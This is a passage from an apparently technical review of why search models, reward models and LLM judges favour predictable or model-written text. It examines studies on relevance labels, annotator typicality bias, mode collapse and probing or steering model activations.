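The proof depends on three assumptions. One is that the averaged vectors of a query and a relevant passage point in the same direction:

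$$\bar{f}(q) = \lambda \bar{f}(d), \quad \lambda > 0$$

Training does push them together. But if they pointed in exactly the same direction for both an original and its rewrite, a search model that compared only directions would give both texts the same score, and there would be no source bias.

BERT's decoder uses a matrix **W** to turn vectors into word predictions, and the proof also assumes that **WW**ᵀ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Wang and colleagues checked a simplified decoder and report that the overall size of **WW**ᵀ was about 50 times the size of its diagonal. They take this as support for the assumption, but the two sizes would be equal if it held.

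The proof also assumes that the encoder and decoder still match after fine-tuning, so that the decoder can recover a passage from its vectors. If this held exactly, every passage would have the lowest possible perplexity, and no differences in perplexity would remain to affect the scores.

The theorem covers only models that average their token vectors, and Wang and colleagues had to make further approximations to get from it to source bias. For instance, they compare the original and the rewrite position by position, although rewriting moves words around. Theorems about neural networks often need unrealistic assumptions and can still describe a real tendency. This one is best read as a reason why the two kinds of training might overlap. Its assumptions don't involve which passages people labelled relevant, so it doesn't explain why the direction of the bias would depend on the labels.

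### Subtracting the perplexity effect

Wang and colleagues used their estimate to correct a search model's scores without retraining it:

$$\tilde{R} = R - \hat{\beta}_2 P$$

Since the estimated effect is negative, this raises the scores of less predictable passages more. With an estimate of −0.5, a passage with a log-perplexity of 1.0 gains 0.5 points and one with 1.4 gains 0.7. The team estimated the effect from 128 DL19 training examples and applied it to all three collections.

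The correction brought the bias closer to zero in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and collection. TAS-B's Relative Δ on DL19 went from −49.2 to −10.0 per cent. Some corrections overshot, and ANCE's Relative Δ on DL19 went from −21.0 to +35.0 per cent. On SCIDOCS, the bias moved further from zero for four of the six models. Ranking quality usually changed by less than two points, although the BERT model's score on TREC-COVID fell from 53.7 to 45.9.

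If penalising low perplexity corrects the bias, that does not show that perplexity caused it. Model-written text tends to have low perplexity, so the penalty lowers its rank whatever the reason it ranked highly. A penalty based on scores from an AI-text detector might work just as well. A perplexity penalty also lowers the rank of human writing that uses plain, predictable language.

### The same model after different training

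The neural search models that Dai's team tested had been fine-tuned on MS MARCO, so their shared bias might have come from that collection. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) compared search models before and after different kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives the Relative Δ for one of these models, Contriever, when only the top result counts. Before fine-tuning, Contriever had learned from text without relevance labels.

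| Contriever's fine-tuning | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Original passages of the collection tested | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Rewritten passages of the collection tested | −57.1 | −49.7 |

Contriever preferred human text before it was fine-tuned, and fine-tuning on MS MARCO reversed that preference. Other models trained without labelled data showed no consistent preference. E5 strongly favoured the rewrites on SciFact (−117.2) and the originals on NQ320K (+51.0). If E5 had inherited a general preference for predictable text from BERT's original training, it should have favoured the rewrites on both datasets.

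The results for the other models after fine-tuning on MS MARCO are less useful, because Xion and Nejdl's training seems to have damaged some of them. One version of AugTriever ranked a relevant passage first for 46.0 per cent of SciFact queries before this training and 9.7 per cent afterwards. Contriever's result is more reliable because it comes from a publicly released version that still worked well.

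On NQ320K, replacing human training passages with rewrites of the same meaning moved Contriever from +96.4 to −49.7. Contriever may have learned to favour the style of its training passages. It may also have favoured their exact wording, if some test passages had appeared in its training. That would resemble the mere-exposure effect in people more than a preference for predictable text in general.

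### A search model's own perplexity

Wang and colleagues measured perplexity under ordinary BERT, but fine-tuning changes a model, so a passage that is predictable to BERT may not be predictable to the search model built on it. Search models cannot predict words because developers discard BERT's language-model head, the part that does this. Xion and Nejdl reattached the head and measured how often the version of a passage with lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score. If perplexity determined the preference, the lower-perplexity version should score higher far more than half the time.

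They agreed at about the 50 per cent rate expected by chance. On SciFact, the rate was 42.2 per cent for Contriever before fine-tuning and 46.1 per cent after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. With 300 queries, 42.2 per cent is probably really below 50 per cent, but the difference between 46.1 and 50 per cent could be due to chance.

Before fine-tuning, Contriever favoured the originals on SciFact. If the rewrites were more predictable to it, the two measures should disagree more often than not, which would account for the 42.2 per cent. This result counts against perplexity as a general cause of preferences, but does little to explain why other models favour rewrites. The 46.1 per cent is more relevant to source bias because Contriever favoured the rewrites after fine-tuning.

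How much weight this result deserves depends on whether the reattached head still works. The head was trained on BERT's vectors, and both Contriever's original training and its fine-tuning changed those vectors. If the changes were large, the head's predictions would be mostly noise, which would also agree with the rankings about half the time. Wang and colleagues had reattached the head to their own search models and found that models with lower perplexity generally ranked passages better. They took this as evidence that the head still worked, but Contriever did not fit the pattern.

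Researchers could check the head by comparing how well it and the original BERT predict hidden words. They could also freeze the search model, train a new head on ordinary text and repeat the comparison. If the new head predicted words well and agreement stayed near 50 per cent, the case against the perplexity explanation would be much stronger.

### Relevance labels and a learned shortcut

Huang and colleagues tested 13 search models on 14 collections. The five models trained mainly on relevance labels favoured the rewrites on every collection. The other eight had no shared preference. For example, BCE, a general-purpose embedding model, favoured human text on 12 of the 14 collections, while GTE, a similar model, favoured the rewrites on 13.

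They then fine-tuned three of the other models on MS MARCO. Contriever's bias on that collection fell from +0.280 to +0.012, so most of its preference for human text disappeared. Its bias shifted towards model-written text on 11 of the 14 collections. On the other three, it had already favoured the rewrites and now favoured them less. On HotpotQA, for example, its bias went from −0.273 to −0.004. Fine-tuning therefore seems to replace a model's earlier preferences, whatever their direction, with a usually mild preference for rewrites.

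Huang and colleagues trace this preference to the relevance labels. In MS MARCO, passages that people labelled relevant had perplexity 0.21 standard deviations lower than the rest of the collection, and the rewrites had perplexity 0.27 standard deviations lower than the originals. A search model that learned from these labels to favour lower perplexity would therefore also favour the rewrites, even if its training data contained none.

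*Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) describes how the labels may favour some passages. Annotators see only part of a collection, and the passages they mark as relevant tend to be complete, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics. Niche, fragmentary or highly technical passages often go unjudged. Valentini and colleagues found that search models favour the summaries whatever the query, which makes the other passages harder to find even when they are relevant.

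The usual training method makes such a shortcut likely. With unlimited data and an ideal model, the score would approach the logarithm of how much more common a passage is among the labelled passages for a query than among the negatives. Huang and colleagues split this into a part for the meaning *M* and a part for surface features *A*, such as fluency:

$$s^*(q,d) = \log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(M \mid q)}{p_{\text{neg}}(M \mid q)} + \log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(A \mid q, M)}{p_{\text{neg}}(A \mid q, M)} + C(q)$$

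*C* is the same for every passage, so it does not affect the ranking. Suppose that, among passages with the same meaning, 60 per cent of the labelled ones are polished but only 40 per cent of the negatives. A polished passage then gains ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, and an unpolished one loses the same amount. If both groups were equally polished, the term would be zero.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training BERT-based search models with different negatives. The average bias was only −0.023 when the negatives were passages that people had labelled relevant to other queries. It was −0.097 when they added negatives found by searching the whole collection, and −0.109 when they used only those.

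Such negatives are also harder to tell apart from the right answer, which might have caused the difference. To test this, the researchers searched for difficult negatives only among passages labelled relevant to other queries. The average bias was again −0.023. This is the best evidence that the labels matter, because the researchers changed the training data but not the model.

Differences in the negatives may also explain an apparent contradiction. Xion and Nejdl found that fine-tuning on NQ320K made models favour human text. Huang and colleagues found that DPR, a search model trained only on the related collection Natural Questions, favoured rewrites on all 14 collections, with an average bias of −0.263. DPR's negatives included passages found by a search. If Xion and Nejdl drew their negatives from the labelled passages of other queries, as the simplest version of this training does,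 their models had no difference in polish between relevant passages and negatives to learn from.

### How much of the shortcut is perplexity?

None of these experiments shows that perplexity is the feature the models learned. Across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, Huang and colleagues found correlations between perplexity and relevance scores of only −0.021 to −0.033 for the five models trained on labels. Perplexity therefore accounts for at most about 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores. The rewrites' perplexity is 0.27 standard deviations lower than the originals', so even the strongest correlation predicts that rewrites would score less than 0.01 standard deviations higher.

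The true effect could be larger than the correlation suggests. In most pairs, the passage has little to do with the query, so differences in subject outweigh other influences on the score. A few garbled passages with very high perplexities can also weaken the correlation, and using the logarithm of perplexity would help to prevent this. When two versions of a passage have almost the same score, a small advantage can decide which ranks first. A more direct test would correlate the difference in log-perplexity between each original and its rewrite with the difference in their scores.

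Huang and colleagues also found that rewriting moves passages in a fairly consistent direction in the space of embeddings, and that this direction partly matches the one from negatives to labelled passages. They reduced source bias by removing that component from each passage's embedding. If **v** is the embedding and **n** is a vector of length 1 in the direction of rewriting, the corrected embedding is:

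$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{n})\,\mathbf{n}$$

This correction left 51.2 per cent of the bias across five models and five collections, compared with 64.5 per cent for Wang's. The new method may work better because the direction captures everything that rewriting typically changes, not only perplexity. For the same reason, the method cannot identify which of these changes contribute to the bias.

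### Inherited preference or learned shortcut

The two explanations are partly compatible. BERT's original training may leave information in its vectors about how typical a passage is, and the relevance labels may determine whether a search model ranks typical passages higher. This would explain why models without labelled training differ in whether they favour rewrites, and why most come to favour them after training on MS MARCO. The gradient theorem would explain why the preference is easy to learn.

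In the stronger version of Wang's explanation, learning to search creates the preference regardless of the labels. This version cannot easily explain two newer results. Changing the authorship of the training passages reversed Contriever's preference on NQ320K, and the choice of negatives had a large effect.

A reversal experiment could help show whether a search model learned a shortcut or inherited a preference for predictable text. Researchers could train the model on labelled passages that are less predictable than the negatives but similar in length, vocabulary and quality. If it had learned a shortcut, it should now learn to favour unpredictable text, much as Unkelbach's participants learned to distrust easy statements. If it had inherited a preference, some of that preference should remain after training. If the training didn't change how it ranked predictable text, the shortcut probably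 depends on another feature, such as completeness.

### From search models to prompted judges

These results may not apply to chat models prompted to act as judges. An embedding summarises a passage before the query arrives, so general qualities such as polish can influence every later score. A prompted judge reads the question and answer together, follows stated criteria and can reason before it decides. MonoT5 also reads both texts together and still strongly prefers rewrites, so joint reading does not itself prevent the bias. However, re-rankers such as monoT5 also learn from relevance labels.

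The effect sizes are not comparable either. Likelihood bias in prompted judges is measured after subtracting human scores, whereas the correlations of −0.021 to −0.033 use a search model's raw scores for mostly irrelevant passages. Their much smaller size therefore does not show that search models are less biased.

Prompted models can also respond to information about the author. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* describes tests of three models that answered questions from source documents and cited them. Telling the models who had written each document changed the quality of their citations by 3 to 18 per cent, and the models could favour documents labelled as human-written. A chat model may therefore favour text labelled as human-written, even if it prefers the wording of model-written text when there is no label.

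The shortcut explanation extends to chat models more easily than the gradient theorem, which concerns BERT's training to predict hidden words and a score made from embeddings. A model can learn a shortcut from any training examples in which the better text also tends to be more predictable. Chat models do not usually learn to judge from relevance labels, but many learn from people's choices between answers, and those choices could favour predictable text in the same way.

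## Preference data: do annotators teach models to favour typical text?

If annotators favour predictable text when choosing between answers, a chat model trained on their choices may learn to write such text and to favour it when judging. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators do have this preference, which they call typicality bias. They see this bias as a cause of mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving a few stock answers. In one of their examples, a model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same pun every time.

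### From comparisons to a trained model

Annotators compare two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts these choices. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between the two scores matters:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance of winning, a lead of 0.2 means 55 per cent and a lead of 2 means 88 per cent.

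Developers use these scores to train a language model. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, because a model that pursued the score alone could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to like. If π_ref is the starting model and π the one in training, the goal is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

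The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the new log-probability of an answer is the old one plus *r*/β, up to a constant, so:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

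If the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent and both receive the same reward, training leaves those probabilities unchanged. In this idealised account, training reduces variety among equally good answers only if the reward favours one of them.

### Comparing equally correct answers

Zhang and colleagues looked for such a preference in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant.

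A regression used the difference in log-probability to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The coefficient, α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. By these estimates, an answer with half the perplexity of the other would get the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time.

The team also analysed all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness, and got slightly lower coefficients of 0.46 and 0.49. The published odds ratios imply that the two answers in a pair differed about twice as much in predictability in this larger set as they did when equally correct, as one would expect if being correct makes an answer easier to predict.

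A broader check used 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference collections, with likelihoods computed under five base models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The preferred answer was more likely than the rejected one in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. These pairs were not matched for correctness, so the whole difference from 50 per cent could arise because better answers tend to be more likely. In one of the collections, UltraFeedback, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

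### Easier or clearer?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the preference for typical text to its being easier to process, citing research on exposure and fluency in people. But the best of those experiments kept the content the same, whereas two HelpSteer answers with the same correctness rating can differ in every other way. A correct answer may ignore half the question or bury the useful part, and annotators should then find it less helpful. If it is also less predictable, as it probably will be, this difference in quality would appear in the regression as typicality bias.

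HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, complexity and verbosity, and adding those scores to the regression would show how much of the coefficient they explain. The regression controls for correctness only roughly, because correctness is rated on a five-point scale and two answers with the same rating can differ in accuracy.

Length is another possible confounder, as it is with model judges, because annotators often choose longer answers. But length can also reflect quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), about 66 per cent of annotators' above-chance preference for better answers was associated with length, but the better answers also tended to be longer.

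The comparison of base models offers some evidence that annotators reward quality more than ease of reading. Larger models' likelihoods agreed with annotators' choices more often, even though surprisal from larger models predicts human reading times less well. If annotators were mainly rewarding text that was easy to read, smaller models' likelihoods should have agreed with their choices more often. Larger models may have agreed more because they are better at predicting correct and relevant answers.

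Comparing only answers with equal correctness ratings could also hide some of the bias. If easy-to-read text seems truer, annotators may have rated it as more correct, and the comparison would then remove that part of the effect.

Researchers could separate ease of reading from clarity by showing people a typical and a less typical wording of the same facts, asking which they prefer, and testing what they understood. If people understood more from the typical wording, annotators would be right to prefer it. If they preferred it without understanding more, ease of reading would be the more likely reason.

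### How a slight preference grows

Zhang and colleagues write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality. Leaving out a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, this is:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Putting this into the formula for the trained model gives:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

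Training therefore raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability towards answers that were already likely. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the power is 6. Suppose two equally good answers start with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Raising 1.5 to the sixth power gives odds of about 11.4 to 1, so the probabilities become about 92 and 8 per cent.

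The annotators in this example have only a slight bias. The bonus gives the likelier answer a lead of 0.5 × ln 1.5, or 0.2 points, so they choose it in 55 per cent of comparisons. Most of the change comes from the weak penalty, which would magnify any other slight preference just as much. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training turned a slight skew towards long answers into a much larger one, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar process for answers that agree with the user. A bonus for typicality, however, consistently reduces variety, because it favours what the base model was already likely to write.

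The measured coefficients do not fit this formula directly. The regression used the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If annotators respond to the average, the power for answers of *n* tokens is:

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta n}$$

For answers of 200 tokens, with the same α and β, the power is only 1.025, so the two answers would move from 60 and 40 per cent to 60.2 and 39.8 per cent.

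Training could still change the kind of answer a model gives. Suppose a base model writes plain and unusual answers equally often, and they are equally good. There are many more possible unusual answers, so each one is less probable. Suppose the plain answers' average log-probability per token is 0.6 higher, roughly one standard deviation of the differences in the matched HelpSteer pairs. With the Llama coefficient and a β of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a plain answer by about 30, making about 97 per cent of answers plain. The HelpSteer result is therefore better evidence for a drift towards plain wording than for a collapse onto the single most likely answer.

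### Where variety disappears

If typicality bias were the main cause of mode collapse, most of the variety should disappear during preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested versions of the open model Olmo 3 after each stage of training. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

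| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss of diversity came while the models were learning to imitate example answers, before any preference training. The Think version learned from the answers of two other models. The Instruct version continued from that stage with examples from more sources and recovered some of the diversity.

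This shows that answers can lose most of their variety with little influence from annotators, since Olmo's preference data came largely from comparisons between stronger and weaker models and from a GPT judge. For the same reason, it does not directly test human typicality bias.

Other explanations concern the training method. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward in itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes. RL-Zero's result suggests that this effect is not always strong. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that answers can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

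Trained models also don't simply write more typical human prose. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how base models and their trained versions continued the same human-written openings. In all five kinds of writing tested, the trained models' text had less word-for-word overlap with a large collection of human text than the base models' text did. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 98.5 per cent of the trained models' continuations and 9.2 per cent of the base models'.

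Training therefore seems to teach a distinctive assistant style that sharpening the base model's probabilities does not fully explain. This style may still be predictable to a base model in an answer to a user's question, even if it is unusual in a novel or news article.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask a model for several answers and their probabilities instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Trained models can evidently still produce more variety than they usually do, but the remedy might work just as well if something other than typicality bias had caused the loss of variety.

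### What reward models inherit

A preference for typical text could come from the underlying language model as well as from annotators. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, so it may keep some of that model's estimates of what text is likely. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked each model questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and recorded its score for every token in the vocabulary as an answer.

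The Llama-based reward models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The probabilities that Llama and Gemma language models gave these words differed in the same way, even before the models had been trained as assistants.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The difference between the two models shrank during training, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many comparisons. Preference data can therefore weaken an inherited leaning, but does not always remove it.

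Single words are a narrow test. Reward models also do not simply copy their base model's probabilities. An earlier paper from the same group, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), found "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" among the top answers of Gemma base models but not among the reward models' top answers. Function words such as "The" also ranked high on many of the probability-based lists, although they make poor answers.

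In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) scored 4,800 whole answers with five reward models and computed each answer's log-probability per byte under ten language models. From each language model's value, they subtracted the median of the other nine models' values, which leaves mainly the predictability specific to that model. The absolute correlation between this difference and the reward averaged about 0.1. For individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

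The reward models therefore favoured some models' styles and penalised others, which is different from a general preference for predictable text. The correlations also don't control for quality. If one language model's style resembles that of the best answers, its likelihoods will correlate with reward even if the reward model inherited nothing from it.

Fein and colleagues' data would allow a better test. Two of their reward models were trained the same way but started from different models, Llama and Qwen. If each gave higher scores to answers that were especially likely under its own starting model, inheritance from the starting model would be a good explanation, because differences in answer quality should affect both reward models alike.

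Even a weak inherited preference could matter when answers are about equally good. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models tend to give such answers substantially different scores. A language model trained on those scores will learn to favour one answer even though people would accept either.

### Confidence as the reward

Some training methods replace the reward model with the language model's own confidence, so more predictable answers score higher by design. One version rewards an answer according to the probability the model gave it, and another rewards low uncertainty about each next token. This can work when a model's correct answers are usually more probable than its wrong ones. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains on five maths and science benchmarks, though they are smaller than the gains from training on the true answers. He, Zuo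 and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that performance rises and then falls, because these methods reinforce the model's existing preferences, including mistaken ones. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer and became more repetitive. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a model rewarded for low uncertainty ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt, although a different measure of confidence avoided this. *OPERA* (2026) instead rewards reasoning that makes a separate reference answer more predictable, so a model cannot raise its score just by repeating itself.

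## Inside the model: separating familiarity from judgments of truth and quality

The studies so far compared the texts that models read with the scores they gave. With an open model, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes between reading a text and scoring it. They can change those numbers while keeping the text the same, which avoids the side effects of rewording.

### Reading and changing activations

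As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each token. These numbers are called activations. Many properties of a text correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations. For example, true statements may lie further along some direction than false ones.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read such a property from the activations. The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

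$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The probe then measures how far along this direction a new statement lies. Probes can also estimate quality. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that probes on small models' activations came close to the scores of full-size judges on reasoning problems, and did much better than prompting the small models for a score.

A probe finds only a property that researchers have chosen and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, splits activations into features without labels. It learns a large stock of directions *d* and rebuilds each activation *x* from a few of them:

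$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

For any one token, nearly all the amounts *a* are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts in which it is active.

To test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Researchers can also ablate the direction (remove it from the activations), as Huang and colleagues did with the direction of rewriting in passage embeddings.

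In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) distinguish three claims about a judge: that a property can be read from the judge's activations, that changing those activations can change its verdict, and that the judge relies on the property in normal use. Probes can establish the first claim, and steering can establish the second. The third is harder to establish because steering can push activations further than any real text would. The hypothesis that judges favour text because it is predictable depends on all three claims.

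### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of familiarity in Google's Gemma 2 models by asking them for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched a sparse autoencoder for features that were active on one group of names and inactive on the other. Some features, mostly in the middle layers, separated known from unknown names in all four categories. One was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

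These features also affected whether the model would answer. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every time, while removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Later parts of the model need to attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, and the feature seems to work partly by reducing that attention. The effects were weaker in two larger models, and the steering used to strengthen the feature was strong, at about twice the size of the activations themselves.

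The sparse autoencoder learned its features from the base model, before any chat training. Chat training therefore seems to have given an existing familiarity signal a new role in deciding when to decline. Training a model to judge could do the same with a predictability signal, but this experiment does not test that.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how features influence one another. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model's output therefore named basketball as Michael Jordan's sport but gave an apology when the question was about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model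 give a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the answer is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The familiar name apparently led the model to answer without the relevant knowledge, much as people can mistake ease of reading for truth.

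The evidence comes from selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Contrary to their account, strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

These features concern whether the model can recall facts about one person or thing, whereas perplexity depends on how probable every token is in its context. A sentence can therefore be improbable despite containing a familiar name, as in "Michael Jordan won the chess title", or be ordinary apart from an unfamiliar name, as in "Michael Batkin was born in London".

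Familiarity and predictability still tend to go together, because misspelt and invented names are improbable as well as unknown. Repetition could separate them. If a prompt mentions Michael Batkin five times, the name becomes easy to predict, but the model still has no stored facts about Batkin. An unknown-name feature that stayed active on the fifth mention would not simply be tracking predictability.

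Neither study had a model judge a text. A judge might mark down an answer full of unfamiliar names, which would fit Wataoka and colleagues' suggestion that judges perform worse on subjects that were rare in their training data. But rewriting the answer in smoother prose would not help if the names were the problem.

### Truth and probability

True statements are usually more probable than false ones, so a probe may seem to detect truth when it only detects probable text. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested for this with Meta's Llama 2 models and simple statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". The correlation between truth and log-probability under the largest model was 0.95 for these translation statements and 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in.

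Adding "not" reversed the relationship between probability and truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates France as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation was −0.89 for negated statements about translations and −0.63 for negated statements about cities. A probe that detected only probability would get most of these statements wrong.

Marks and Tegmark also collected 10,000 texts that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained to distinguish the two endings could tell true from false statements accurately in the Spanish translations, but did worse than chance on sets where truth and probability conflicted. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better, at least in the two larger models. Llama 2's activations therefore contain information about truth beyond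 how probable the text is.

The researchers then steered the models. They showed each model a Spanish translation followed by "This statement is:" and measured how much more probable TRUE was than FALSE, a difference called *D* here. For a false statement, the effect of adding a direction was:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

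An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and 1 means the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as it normally does true ones. If *D* is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the −0.6 to 0.38, the effect is 0.7. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives the corresponding effect for making the model judge them false. The table gives results for directions that the researchers found by subtracting averages.

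| Source of the direction | Llama 2 13B, false to true | Llama 2 13B, true to false | Llama 2 70B, false to true | Llama 2 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The experiment in the last row comes closest to changing predictability inside a model while it makes a judgment. The direction was derived from texts with no facts in them, yet it shifted the smaller model's verdicts at least as much as a truth direction derived from number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark were surprised by this and could not explain it.

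The model may treat probable text as true, or the steering direction could have worked by overlapping with the one for truth. The steering experiment can't separate these explanations because it used only ordinary translations, where truth and probability almost coincide. The result also depended on how the direction was found. Logistic regression gave effects of only 0.05 and 0.08 on the 13B model, although it also gave weak results for truth directions in that model.

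Repeating the experiment on negated translations would help distinguish between two explanations. If the model treats probability as a sign of truth, adding the direction to "The Spanish word 'fruta' does not mean 'goat'" should make TRUE more likely. If the direction instead represents how well two words match, adding it should suggest that "fruta" does mean "goat", and so make TRUE less likely.

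Newer studies have found other ways truth probes can fail. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 16 models and concludes that probes with only two categories, true and false, partly reflect truth but also pick up spurious correlations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained on examples where the truth never conflicted with the answer the prompt prescribed. Such a probe cannot distinguish the two, and testing it on more examples of the same kind does not reveal the problem. Neither finding is specifically about likelihood, but both support Marks and Tegmark's approach of testing a probe on cases where the possible explanations predict different results.

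### An axis for good and true

Judging quality involves more than deciding whether a statement is true. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that models use one main direction for many kinds of evaluation. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and chose 134 statements that it supported and opposed about equally often. They found the direction along which its activations varied most. In one middle layer, this direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision.

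Steering along the axis changed the model's support for the statements and its ratings of whether news headlines were positive. It also changed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but did not significantly affect choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". When the model judged simple claims about alphabetical order, the claims' positions on the axis correlated at 0.995 with their positions on a separately derived truth axis.

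The two axes may be less alike than that figure suggests. Simple true and false claims can form two tight groups, and positions along any two directions that separate those groups well will then be highly correlated. The steering results are better evidence of a shared mechanism, and Lu and colleagues found similar effects in all eight models they tested.

Steering also changed the model's reasoning. When the researchers steered it towards agreeing that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it emphasised their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". If predictability influences a judge through this axis, asking for an explanation before the verdict may not remove the bias, because the explanation could be biased in the same way.

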